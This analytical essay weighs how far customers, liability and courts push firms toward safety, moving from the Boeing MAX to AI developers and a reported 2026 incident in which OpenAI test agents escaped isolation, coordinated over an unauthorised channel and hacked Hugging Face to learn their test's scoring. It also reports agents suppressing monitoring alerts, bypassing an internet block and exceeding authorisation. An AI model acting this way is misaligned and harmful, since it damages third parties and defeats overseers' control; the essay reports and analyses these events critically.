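When switching suppliers is expensive, Boeing loses a sale over a safety problem only if the problem costs the airline more than switching would. Suppose moving to Airbus would cost an airline $8 million per aircraft. The airline will switch if a safety problem with the MAX costs it $10 million per aircraft, but if the problem costs $5 million, it will at most complain and try to negotiate compensation.

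Boeing's *Liabilities, Commitments and Contingencies* reports that in the first half of 2024 the company paid MAX customers $681 million of what it owed them and settled another $221 million through concessions and other in-kind benefits. These benefits are presumably worth most to an airline that keeps buying from Boeing.

The door-plug failure tested the market's response again, on a smaller scale. Boeing set aside $443 million for airlines, about a twentieth of the earlier bill. The ban lasted about a thirtieth as long and covered only one version of the MAX. Net MAX orders fell from 883 in 2023 to 242 in 2024. This may reflect some loss of confidence, but orders vary widely from year to year, and a strike also halted Boeing's production that autumn. Boeing (2025) nevertheless reported that its total backlog had grown to $521 billion by the end of 2024. Net MAX orders recovered to 577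 in 2025.

All this pressure did not make Boeing reliably safe. In the 2021 settlement, prosecutors agreed to drop the fraud charge if the company kept its promises for three years. The door plug came off two days before that period ended, and the Justice Department later concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms. In 2025 the department made a new deal that removed the charge. O'Connor wrote that this deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public", but held that he had no power to refuse it. An appeals court upheld his decision in March 2026.

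### What happens when a company recalls a product

One company's experience could be a fluke. Economists have looked for a more general answer in product recalls, using a method known as an event study. They estimate how a company's shares would have moved on the day of the news, given the movement of the whole market, and attribute the difference to the news:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

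Here α and β describe how the shares usually move relative to the market. For example, a car maker is worth $10 billion and its shares normally match the market (α = 0, β = 1). If the market rises by 1% on the day of a recall and the shares fall by 2%, the abnormal return is −3%, a loss of $300 million. If the direct cost of repairs is $25 million, shareholders have lost twelve times as much.

Later economists cite *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Jarrell and Peltzman, 1985) for a market penalty of twelve times a recall's direct cost. Its sample included 63 car recalls between 1975 and 1981. A penalty that large would be a powerful reason to build safe cars. One reading is that the excess over the direct cost reflects lost reputation, meaning the future buyers who will go elsewhere. Jarrell and Peltzman left open what form the extra costs took, but the possibilities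 included lower sales, more spending on quality and lost political influence.

The estimate is also disputed. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined it, and later reviewers still describe the evidence on the size of the loss as inconclusive. Part of the difficulty is timing. *Security price reactions around product recall announcements* (1986) found that share prices kept reacting for about two months after the *Wall Street Journal* first reported a recall. A study of only the first few days will miss some of the loss, while a study of the full two months will also capture the effects of much unrelated news.

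Even a correct estimate would not separate customers' reactions from other causes. A recall also exposes a company to lawsuits and regulators, as a review by Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) points out, and investors price in all of these at once. Boeing's accounts help because they list several of these costs separately, and the largest items depended on a regulator's order. A twelvefold penalty also could not apply to every harm, because shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth.

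Shareholder losses deter only if they change what managers do, and some management researchers have questioned whether the stock market can control corporate behaviour this way. Managers may accept the risk if they think discovery is unlikely or expect to have moved to another job by then.

Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert tested the effect of recalls on safety directly in *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*. Using 459 yearly observations of car makes from 27 manufacturers between 1995 and 2011, they found that larger recalls led to fewer injuries and fewer recalls later, partly because the cars became more reliable. This is the best evidence here that companies learn from being caught. But it comes from an industry in which dissatisfied buyers can choose among many brands, and Boeing's record after 2021 is a reason not to assume the same of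 an industry with two suppliers.

### How far the case carries over to AI

Boeing lost a lot of money because regulators could stop its deliveries, and it kept most of its customers because they had no practical alternative. Regulators had that power because an airliner needs their approval before it can carry passengers, and they can suspend that approval for a whole fleet within a day. Without a grounding, Boeing would have lost much less money in 2019, and more people would probably have died. Developers have released most AI models without needing similar approval.

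Crashes are also unusually easy to attribute. The public knows which aircraft crashed and how many people were on board, and two similar crashes within five months pointed to a common cause. It may take far longer to establish that a fraud or a break-in involved an AI system, let alone whose.

Market punishment could be stronger or weaker for AI developers than it was for Boeing. A software company that distrusts one model can often switch to a rival's within days, with no pilots to retrain and no ten-year queue. While several developers offer similar models, their customers may be able to punish them harder than airlines could punish Boeing. But Boeing and Airbus were near equals, so an airline that waited long enough could get an equivalent aircraft. If one AI developer were years ahead, its customers could not get the same capability from a rival. A developer that withdraws a model from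 sale can also keep using it, whereas a grounded airliner earns its maker nothing.

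## Claude Mythos Preview: an advantage that does not wait for customers

Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview in its own work for six weeks before announcing the model on 7 April 2026, and chose not to put it on general sale. This makes the model a test of Askell and colleagues' claim that a large enough lead is worth having even without customers.

Anthropic explains the decision in the model's system card, a document that reports the model's tests and risks. Early signs during training suggested that the model would be unusually capable, so Anthropic held a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, to check that the model would not damage the company's own infrastructure. Anthropic then opened the model to staff on 24 February. In testing, the model found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers, in major operating systems and web browsers.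 Anthropic therefore withheld the model from general release, although the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk did not require this.

The UK government's AI Security Institute confirmed much of the hacking ability in its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack. It did so in 3 of its 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether it would get into a well-defended system.

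Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the fragments of text a model reads and writes), but also committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries in June.

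OpenAI caught up within weeks. It released GPT-5.5 in April, and in May the AI Security Institute reported that this model had also finished the 32-step attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. By then a newer version of Mythos Preview was finishing it in 6 of 10 and had completed a second simulated attack that the first version had failed to complete. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* recounts that sceptics cited GPT-5.5 as evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated, because it matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and no catastrophe had followed its launch. The lack of a catastrophe is weak evidence about safety, since attackers need time to use a new tool and most attempts never become public.

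### Fifty customers and no open market

Companies can't punish a developer by taking their business elsewhere if they were never able to buy its model. For two months only about 50 organisations could use Mythos Preview, and much of their use was free, covered by $100 million in credits, which buys 800 billion output tokens at the listed price. If every partner had stopped using the model in protest, Anthropic would have lost little revenue and saved some computing costs.

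As security companies and makers of operating systems, those partners can judge a hacking tool far better than an ordinary buyer can, and by early June they had reported more than 10,000 serious flaws found with the model. But they saw how it behaved on their own code and had no comparable view of how Anthropic used it internally.

Anthropic was also still selling its other models, and a serious accident with Mythos Preview could have driven those customers away. The risk of losing them was probably the strongest market pressure on the company. Anthropic was far less independent of its customers than step 3 requires.

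The market opened in June, when Anthropic released its next model in two forms. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards that block dangerous work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. A small group of trusted partners got Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted. By November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted users could buy a stronger model for $8 and $40 per million tokens, 68% less than the price of Mythos Preview. Competition or cheaper computing may each explain part of the cut.

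The episode supports the claim that such a lead has value before any sale. For a time Anthropic knew about thousands of flaws in other people's software, and criminals and spy agencies pay well for that knowledge. Anthropic chose to help defenders, but no customer or court required it to, and a less scrupulous developer might have chosen differently.

### Using a model to build the next one

A developer can also benefit from a model by using it to build the next one sooner. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. A typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would with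 no AI.

Anthropic also gives each new model the same small research exercise, speeding up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Claude is weaker at choosing what to work on. Anthropic selected 129 moments when a researcher had pursued an unhelpful direction and asked its models what they would have done next. A separate Claude preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64% of cases, but the comparison favors the model because Anthropic had picked moments when people went wrong.

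In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This would be a very fast change, but Anthropic measured it itself and used its own models to make the ratings. The company says that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and it has found no sustained doubling of its overall pace. In the system card passages quoted in *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, Anthropic credits human research for Mythos Preview's identifiable gains and says that early claims that the model had made major contributions did not hold up.

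These findings are compatible because coding is only part of a research project. Suppose coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it eight times faster. The project now takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.56 of its former time, so it runs about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would only run twice as fast, because people would still have to choose experiments, wait for results and check the work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has already become the bottleneck at the company.

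A doubling matters because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at the point where AI compresses two years of progress into one. The system card concludes that Mythos Preview does not reach this threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. METR's reported estimate from November, a speed-up of 1.9 times, is just below it. At that speed, a developer whose rivals had no AI help would gain 0.9 years on them every year and would need about eleven years to build a ten-year lead. Its actual rivals use AI too, so its lead would grow more slowly. Internal use could produce the lead in step 2 in much less than eleven years only if the speed-up kept growing or one developer's tools were far better than everyone else's.

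### When safety testing pays

Suppose testing a model for longer cuts the risk of an accident from 10% to 2%, and the delay costs the developer $1 billion. If an accident would send $20 billion of sales to rivals, the extra testing saves 8% of that on average, or $1.6 billion, and a developer interested only in profit will do it. If customers have few alternatives and only $2 billion could leave, the extra testing saves $0.16 billion and the developer will skip it. The developer breaks even when $12.5 billion of sales is at risk.

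Suppose the delay also adds a 10% chance of losing a prize worth $500 billion to a rival. The prize might be control of a market, or an advantage that needs no market. This adds $50 billion to the expected cost of delay, so testing costs $51 billion and saves at most $1.6 billion. For testing to be worthwhile, an accident would have to cost the developer about $640 billion. Courts would have to impose almost all of that cost, and few companies could pay it.

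If an accident would also destroy the $500 billion prize, a developer that skips testing and would otherwise be sure of winning has a 90% chance of collecting it, for an expected value of $450 billion. With testing, the developer has a 90% chance of staying ahead and a 98% chance of avoiding an accident, for an expected value of $441 billion. Skipping testing still comes out about $8 billion ahead once the smaller sums are included, even though the developer bears a large share of the damage itself.

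These numbers are invented, but companies do face this pressure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. It adds that many of the potential harms fall on third parties, whose losses the calculation leaves out.

### A model of the race

The calculation treats rivals' behavior as fixed, although each of them faces the same choice. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyzes what happens when they all respond to one another. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

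A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Skill decides the race when μ is large, but a team can easily make up for a lack of skill by cutting corners when μ is small.

Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s·e to it, so the gain is ε·s·e/μ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster if it would have won anyway, which is ε/n because each team wins equally often. The teams stop cutting when the two are equal:

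s = μ / (e·n), or full safety if μ is at least e·n.

More teams therefore mean less safety. When each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), so weaker teams take larger risks. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team wins with safety s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. Both values are again capped at 1. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster for μ = 1.5 and e = 1.

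| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 70% |
| Only its own capability | 50% | 75% |
| Everyone's capability | 52% | 75% |

Extra teams raise the risk in all three cases here. But when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than corner-cutting, adding teams can lower the risk, because a weak and reckless team becomes less likely to win.

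Armstrong and colleagues leave out both customers and courts, but damages are easy to add. Suppose a team that causes a disaster must pay L, measured as a multiple of the value of success, and the courts survive to collect it. In the case where nobody knows anyone's capability, the same reasoning gives

s = (μ(1 + L) + n·L) / (n(e + L)),

and every team chooses full safety once L reaches en/μ − 1. With the table's values, two teams need to face damages of only a third of the prize. Five teams need to face 2.3 times the prize, which is more than the winner would have gained by succeeding. Liability can work in this race, but the sum it requires grows with the number of rivals, and so does the chance that the company responsible cannot pay it.

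Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the two forces that make companies hurry. Companies compete for the prize, and each considers only its own share of the danger that its speed creates for all of them, which is the hazard externality. In Gan's illustrative scenario, three companies pass through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, whereas a common limit on research would extend it to 69 months.

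Gan's model has no liability term, but a perfect liability rule would work much like removing the externality, since each company would pay for the danger it imposed on the others. Gan's figures imply that this alone would close at least 60% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and coordination when the risk at full speed is 75%, and about 80% when it is 25%. These are upper limits on what liability could achieve, because in the model a catastrophe destroys every company's stake and leaves nobody able to pay, so the companies would have to face the cost beforehand.

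The models reach different conclusions about whether information makes a race safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race is safest when nobody knows how capable anyone is. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* qualifies this by finding that rivals compete less if they discover that they are far apart in capability, but cut more corners if they discover that they are close. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider whether companies know that a rival has stopped. If two rational companies can see this immediately, neither goes beyond a certain level of danger, because each knows that if it stops, the other will too. If they find out slowly enough, both may race until there is a disaster. A company might therefore calm a race by hiding how well its model performs, but it makes the race worse if it hides whether it has paused.

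People behave somewhat as the models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and paid better. The experimenters varied the maximum risk to the player from 10% to 90%. They concluded that fear of falling behind, early habits and the opponent's choices help to explain unsafe play, along with attitudes to risk. The game leaves out the lawyers, boards and reputations that influence a company's real decisions, so it is better evidence about the temptation to develop unsafely than about how often companies do so.

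### How long a lead lasts

The lead in frontier AI changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, according to Epoch AI's data, and lasted a median of only about seven weeks. Open models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed ones.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also found the top companies close together in March 2026, in ratings based on people's votes between two models' answers. Anthropic had 1,503 points and OpenAI had 1,481. On the chess scale that inspired these ratings, a 22-point gap means voters would prefer the leader's answer about 53% of the time.

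Anthropic's staff had by then been using Mythos Preview for weeks, and no public ranking included it. Even so, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two months after Anthropic first used Mythos Preview internally, and presumably had GPT-5.5 for some time before releasing it. That gap is much shorter than the decade that Askell and colleagues imagine.

The economist Robin Hanson would expect leads to stay short. In a long debate with Yudkowsky that began in 2008, he argued that progress comes mostly from many small improvements in many places. Companies copy, buy and rediscover one another's ideas, so no single project gets far ahead of the rest of the economy. If he is right, society can control AI developers much as it controls other powerful organisations. Companies and governments already achieve things that no individual could, he argues, and competition and law mostly keep them in check. Customers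 choose between rivals, competitors have reason to expose each other's failures, and the law punishes theft and injury. He proposes a special liability rule only for the possibility that an AI improves itself suddenly and escapes control.

The record of 2024 to 2026 fits Hanson's picture of small leads better than Yudkowsky's picture of a runaway project, but small leads may not be safe. In Armstrong and colleagues' public-information case, a leader that is ahead by 0.1 with enmity at 1 chooses a safety level of only 0.1, while a leader that is ahead by 1 can choose full safety. Close rivals let customers switch, but they also give every developer a reason to hurry. Hanson's argument therefore works best for harms that customers notice and courts can price, and less well for rare disasters that a hurried company would prefer to ignore.

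Askell and colleagues cite research suggesting that perpetual contests to stay ahead tend to become monopolies held by the leader. The lead in AI has changed seventeen times, so there is no sign of this yet, but internal use could bring it about if the best model speeds up its owner's research more than rivals' models speed up theirs.

### When courts cannot reach the defendant

A court order works only because someone will enforce it. Banks freeze accounts, officials seize servers, and police can arrest a director who refuses to obey. A company with a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense, a lead large enough to dominate the world, could ignore all of this. Long before that point, a developer might make enforcement slow and uncertain if its systems could break into the computers of banks and police forces and protect the developer's own.

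No developer came close to that in 2026. After the June release, the US government issued an export-control directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic apologised to its customers for the disruption, and restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations only after the government approved. The hacking ability that made the model valuable had also drawn the government's attention, and the government could still stop the company from supplying it. Internal use is harder to police, because officials may not know that a model exists.

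Courts have leverage over a company because it has money to lose and directors who fear prison, but a model that escaped its developer's control and copied itself onto rented servers would have neither. The developer might obey every court order and still be unable to stop the model.

In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic examines an earlier stage of the same danger, in which a model with wide access inside an organisation tampers with its systems or decisions. For example, the model might alter the results of safety research. The developer would then believe its tests had gone well, so the threat of damages would not make it more careful. Anthropic judged the overall risk from such misbehaviour by Mythos Preview to be very low, though higher than for its earlier models. If a later model escaped, a court could bankrupt the company that built it, but this would not bring the model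 back under control.

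## The Hugging Face attack: what customers and courts did

In July 2026 OpenAI lost control of some of its AI agents for about two and a half days. An agent is an AI system that splits a goal into steps and carries them out with little human direction. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Between 11 and 13 July the agents got out and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, whose website lets developers share AI models and datasets.

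Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). It announced this the next day, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A separate METR investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

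METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face said they were after the answers, according to the Vietnamese newspaper report *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* (SGGP). On either account, the agents attacked another company to improve their scores. They reached five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on its other models, applications and software packages. OpenAI said its own customers' data and commercial services were unaffected.

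OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Hugging Face had not bought the agents from OpenAI and was harmed as a third party. OpenAI's customers lost nothing directly, so they had no immediate financial reason to leave.

Testing before release is also one of the ex ante measures that Askell and colleagues prefer to lawsuits. A complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company ran its tests without the filters meant to stop high-risk hacking. Testers have reason to switch such filters off, because a model that refuses to hack reveals little about how well it can. But this makes the test dangerous if the model isn't properly contained. Anthropic had the same problem, disclosing on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April.

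### OpenAI's sales after the attack

OpenAI's revenue appears to have grown quickly in the following weeks. On 13 August *The Business Times* reported that its revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $40 billion. On 29 September Axios put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. Both figures came from unnamed sources. Bloomberg also reported on 29 September that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, compared with $852 billion in March.

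The reported rise in revenue from $40 billion to $70 billion in 47 days deserves some suspicion, because at that pace revenue would multiply dozens of times within a year. The August figure may have been out of date when it appeared, or the two figures may be based on different measures of revenue.

Even accurate figures could not show that the attack cost OpenAI nothing. The cost is the difference between the revenue it earned and the revenue it would have earned without the attack, and nobody can observe the second number. OpenAI also began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, between the two reports. Annual revenue would rise from $40 billion to $70 billion if the new model added $30 billion and the attack cost nothing, or if the model added $35 billion and the attack drove away $5 billion of business.

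Economists use event studies to measure how product recalls affect share prices, but OpenAI had yet to list its shares. Comparing OpenAI with another company is also difficult, because Anthropic, the most natural choice, had just disclosed its own breaches. Total revenue can also hide departures, since thousands of new subscribers may make up for the revenue lost when a bank leaves over security.

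If the figures are even roughly right, there was no collapse like Boeing's after regulators grounded the MAX. No regulator took ChatGPT off the market after the attack, and customers who disliked what had happened at Hugging Face could keep using a product that still worked.

### Contracts that leave customers with the bill

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working for OpenAI. Businesses also run their own agents on models they rent from a developer, and the contract between the business and the developer largely determines which of them pays for a mistake.

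An article by the law firm Dickinson Wright, *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), warns that a major AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The article discusses these terms alongside the lawsuits against OpenAI, but the wording matches new terms from Meta. National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* quotes the clause, which took effect on 30 October 2026 and leaves customers with "any and all risks" of Meta's AI features. Rijo's *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits* (2026) explains that advertisers were already responsible for AI output when they chose to use Meta's tools. The new clause also covers features that Meta switches on itself.

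OpenAI has used similar words for years. Its *Business terms* (2023) make customers "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for checking that the output is accurate and suitable. The same rule is in OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement and was still on the company's website in June 2026, so it was not a response to the attack. It is narrower than Meta's clause because it concerns what a customer does with the output rather than every risk of the feature.

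Other parts of the services agreement matter more when losses are large. OpenAI supplies its services "as is", and neither side can normally recover lost profits or punitive damages from the other. The agreement caps each side's total liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, except for gross negligence, wilful misconduct and each side's promises to cover certain claims by outsiders. Disputes go to private arbitration instead of open court. According to Reworked, every major provider of AI to businesses disclaims the accuracy of its output, and liability caps like this one are typical. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) had already told businesses in February that they would often bear the risk of what an agent does.

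Suppose a firm pays OpenAI $200,000 a year and an agent wrongly deletes records, causing a loss of $5 million. Unless one of the exceptions applies, OpenAI owes the firm at most $200,000, or 4% of the loss. If an agent in an application the firm has built breaks into another company's computers, that company has signed nothing, so the contract does not stop it from suing OpenAI. But the firm has agreed to cover claims against OpenAI that relate to the firm's own applications, so OpenAI may be able to recover the money from the firm.

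In theory, this need not make AI less safe, because buyers who bear the risk will pay less for a dangerous system, as with the faulty heater. But they have to be able to judge the risk, and *National Law Review* points out that customers have the least insight into how the model behaves. They are also the least able to change its behavior, yet the contracts place much of the cost on them.

OpenAI could not pass the cost of the July attack on to a customer, because it had built the agents, set their task and run the test itself. Product liability law fits internal use poorly, but a court willing to apply another rule would have little doubt that OpenAI was in charge.

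Customers and the press can change a developer's behaviour quickly when its terms affect customers directly. In November OpenAI launched a service for businesses with terms that, according to lawyers, could have made customers give up unrelated legal claims against it. Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns* reports that OpenAI narrowed the clause within hours of the publication's first questions. At least one advertising agency, Exverus, pulled running advertisements from Meta's platforms to remove changes that the AI had made. These problems are easy to fix, however, whereas making agents safe to test may delay a developer's most valuable models.

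### The lawsuits over the attack

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September. *OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that this appeared to be the first public case seeking to hold a developer liable for harm caused by its rogue AI. Hugging Face is not a party to the suit.

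LASST relies on two California laws. The Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act forbids knowingly accessing computers without permission. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful and unfair business practices, and LASST uses it to bring the hacking claim to court. The group says it was itself injured because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the attack. If the court rejects that argument, the case could end without a ruling on whether OpenAI broke the law.

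The other obstacle is intent. Hacking laws generally require intentional or knowing conduct, which Dickinson Wright explains is difficult to prove against a company that did not know what its agents were doing. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI's staff either knew or were wilfully blind, meaning they avoided finding out. LASST points to OpenAI's decision to switch off safeguards and give the agents tasks they could not solve as intended. The complaint also cites AB 316, a California law that stops a company from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm on its own.

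LASST wants an injunction rather than damages. The court order would bar OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without permission. Much of this is already illegal, and the word "knowingly" could weaken the order. If another group of agents escaped and took OpenAI by surprise, the company could argue that it had not broken the order. An injunction would still help, because a company that disobeys one can face penalties without a new lawsuit, and because each further escape would make it harder for OpenAI to claim it was surprised. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Axios that he hoped an injunction would give the whole industry a reason to change how it develops AI.

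OpenAI called the case "completely without merit". Dickinson Wright reports that OpenAI defended itself by pointing to its technical report, its decision to slow development, and a model it had held back for not meeting its safety standards.

An injunction may matter more than compensation here. If the attack cost Hugging Face $50 million in repairs and lost business, a company with revenue of $40 billion a year would take in that much in about eleven hours. Paying it could fully compensate Hugging Face and still have little effect on the company, even though the same failure might do far greater damage next time. Some legal scholars want punitive damages after near misses for this reason.

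California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought a broader case on 16 November. He argues that OpenAI is a public nuisance, meaning that its conduct unreasonably interferes with rights the whole public shares, as a factory's does when it pollutes a river. He also accuses the company of deceiving the public about safety. Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up any profits from the practices he objects to. Giving up profits could cost OpenAI much more than paying compensation, but the state would have to show which profits came from risky testing, when an internal test earns no money by itself.

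An ninh Thủ đô's *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng* reports the state's position that the technology may be new but the laws on nuisance and unfair business are not. *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing* (Grande, 2026) quotes the state's description of the attack as "entirely foreseeable". Foreseeability is also the part of a negligence case that a sudden jump in capability would weaken most.

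The record partly supports both sides. In May, an attack involving hundreds of software packages hit RubyGems, a registry where programmers share code. Independent researchers later traced it to a group of OpenAI agents, and OpenAI has said it is investigating. If OpenAI knew of such behaviour before July, it could hardly claim that the Hugging Face attack was unimaginable. But the link to OpenAI became public only after July, which also shows that an AI developer's part in an attack can stay hidden for months.

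California's complaint shows how legal pressure can both bring information about AI risks to light and discourage companies from producing it. According to SGGP, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had made only 27 of those cases public. Bonta also used OpenAI's own publications against it. In October the company had reported that agents at work inside OpenAI could suppress monitoring alerts, and a month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Ramakrishnan's worry that fear of lawsuits discourages developers from studying their own risks applies here, because a company's lawyers may well notice that the research it publishes can be used against it.

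OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. Bonta blames a culture at OpenAI that puts growth and speed ahead of safety, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). Both claims could be true. If every developer runs similar tests under similar pressure, an order against one will leave most of the danger in place unless the others change their conduct to avoid similar orders.

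The attack also affected older lawsuits, including Florida's. The state's Attorney General had sued OpenAI by the beginning of June, before the attack, under Florida's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices and under common law. On 28 September, he asked the court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models "without third-party approved safety guardrails", advertising ChatGPT as safe, accurate or reliable, or offering it to minors in Florida. The suit also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, so he could be held personally liable.

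Of the orders plaintiffs have sought, Florida's would come closest to giving a court the power to block development. A judge in one state would be using consumer-protection law to do a job that legislators might otherwise give to a specialist regulator, and the decision would apply to a company that sells worldwide.

US Senator Josh Hawley also opened an inquiry into the attack in September. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios reported that the FTC inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, so the attack cannot have prompted it.

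Neither LASST's case nor California's appears to have produced a ruling by December 2026. Hugging Face did not bring either case. A victim may prefer to negotiate in private, and the public may never learn the terms, as with most of the families who sued Boeing.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic paused

The companies changed their behaviour well before any court could make them do so.

| Date (2026) | Event |
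|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses breaches during its own tests |
| 18 August | OpenAI says it has paused part of its training for two weeks |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts its largest training run, which it had kept on hold |
| 31 August | Anthropic says it has halted some tests and paused riskier training |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins to release GPT-6 Astra |
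| 20 September | An OpenAI agent gets around a block on internet access |
| By 25 September | OpenAI announces a second, wider pause |
| 28 September | News emerges that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra; Florida asks for an injunction |
| 29 September | LASST sues |
| 16 November | California sues |

In its first pause, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on models it was preparing to release. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks and halted outside hacking tests.

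In its second, broader pause, OpenAI said it would stop all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI's report said the company did this because of the agent of 20 September, which had contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the decision to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. Three days after the pause became public, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

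These decisions were probably a large sacrifice. By Epoch AI's count, a lead in frontier AI has typically lasted about seven weeks, and two weeks is more than a quarter of that. The pauses are therefore evidence against the most pessimistic view of the race, that no company will slow down while its rivals are close. Announcing the pauses may have helped OpenAI and Anthropic, since companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model find it easier to stop when each can see that the other has stopped.

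There was no court judgment that could have caused any of this, and the suits by LASST and California came too late to have caused the decisions directly. Expected liability is harder to rule out. By August OpenAI's lawyers must have foreseen lawsuits over the attack, and Florida was already suing the company over ChatGPT. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic regards liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question, and such uncertainty can make a company either more or less cautious. OpenAI later cited its slowdown in its defence, but this doesn't show that it slowed down to limit its liability, because a defendant would cite a helpful fact whatever its original motive.

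The timing of the second pause is evidence that OpenAI was not acting mainly to avoid paying damages. As far as the reports show, the agent of 20 September caused little or no harm to anyone outside the company, so OpenAI had less reason to fear lawsuits than in July. Yet it imposed a wider pause. The incident mattered because it suggested that the new safeguards had failed.

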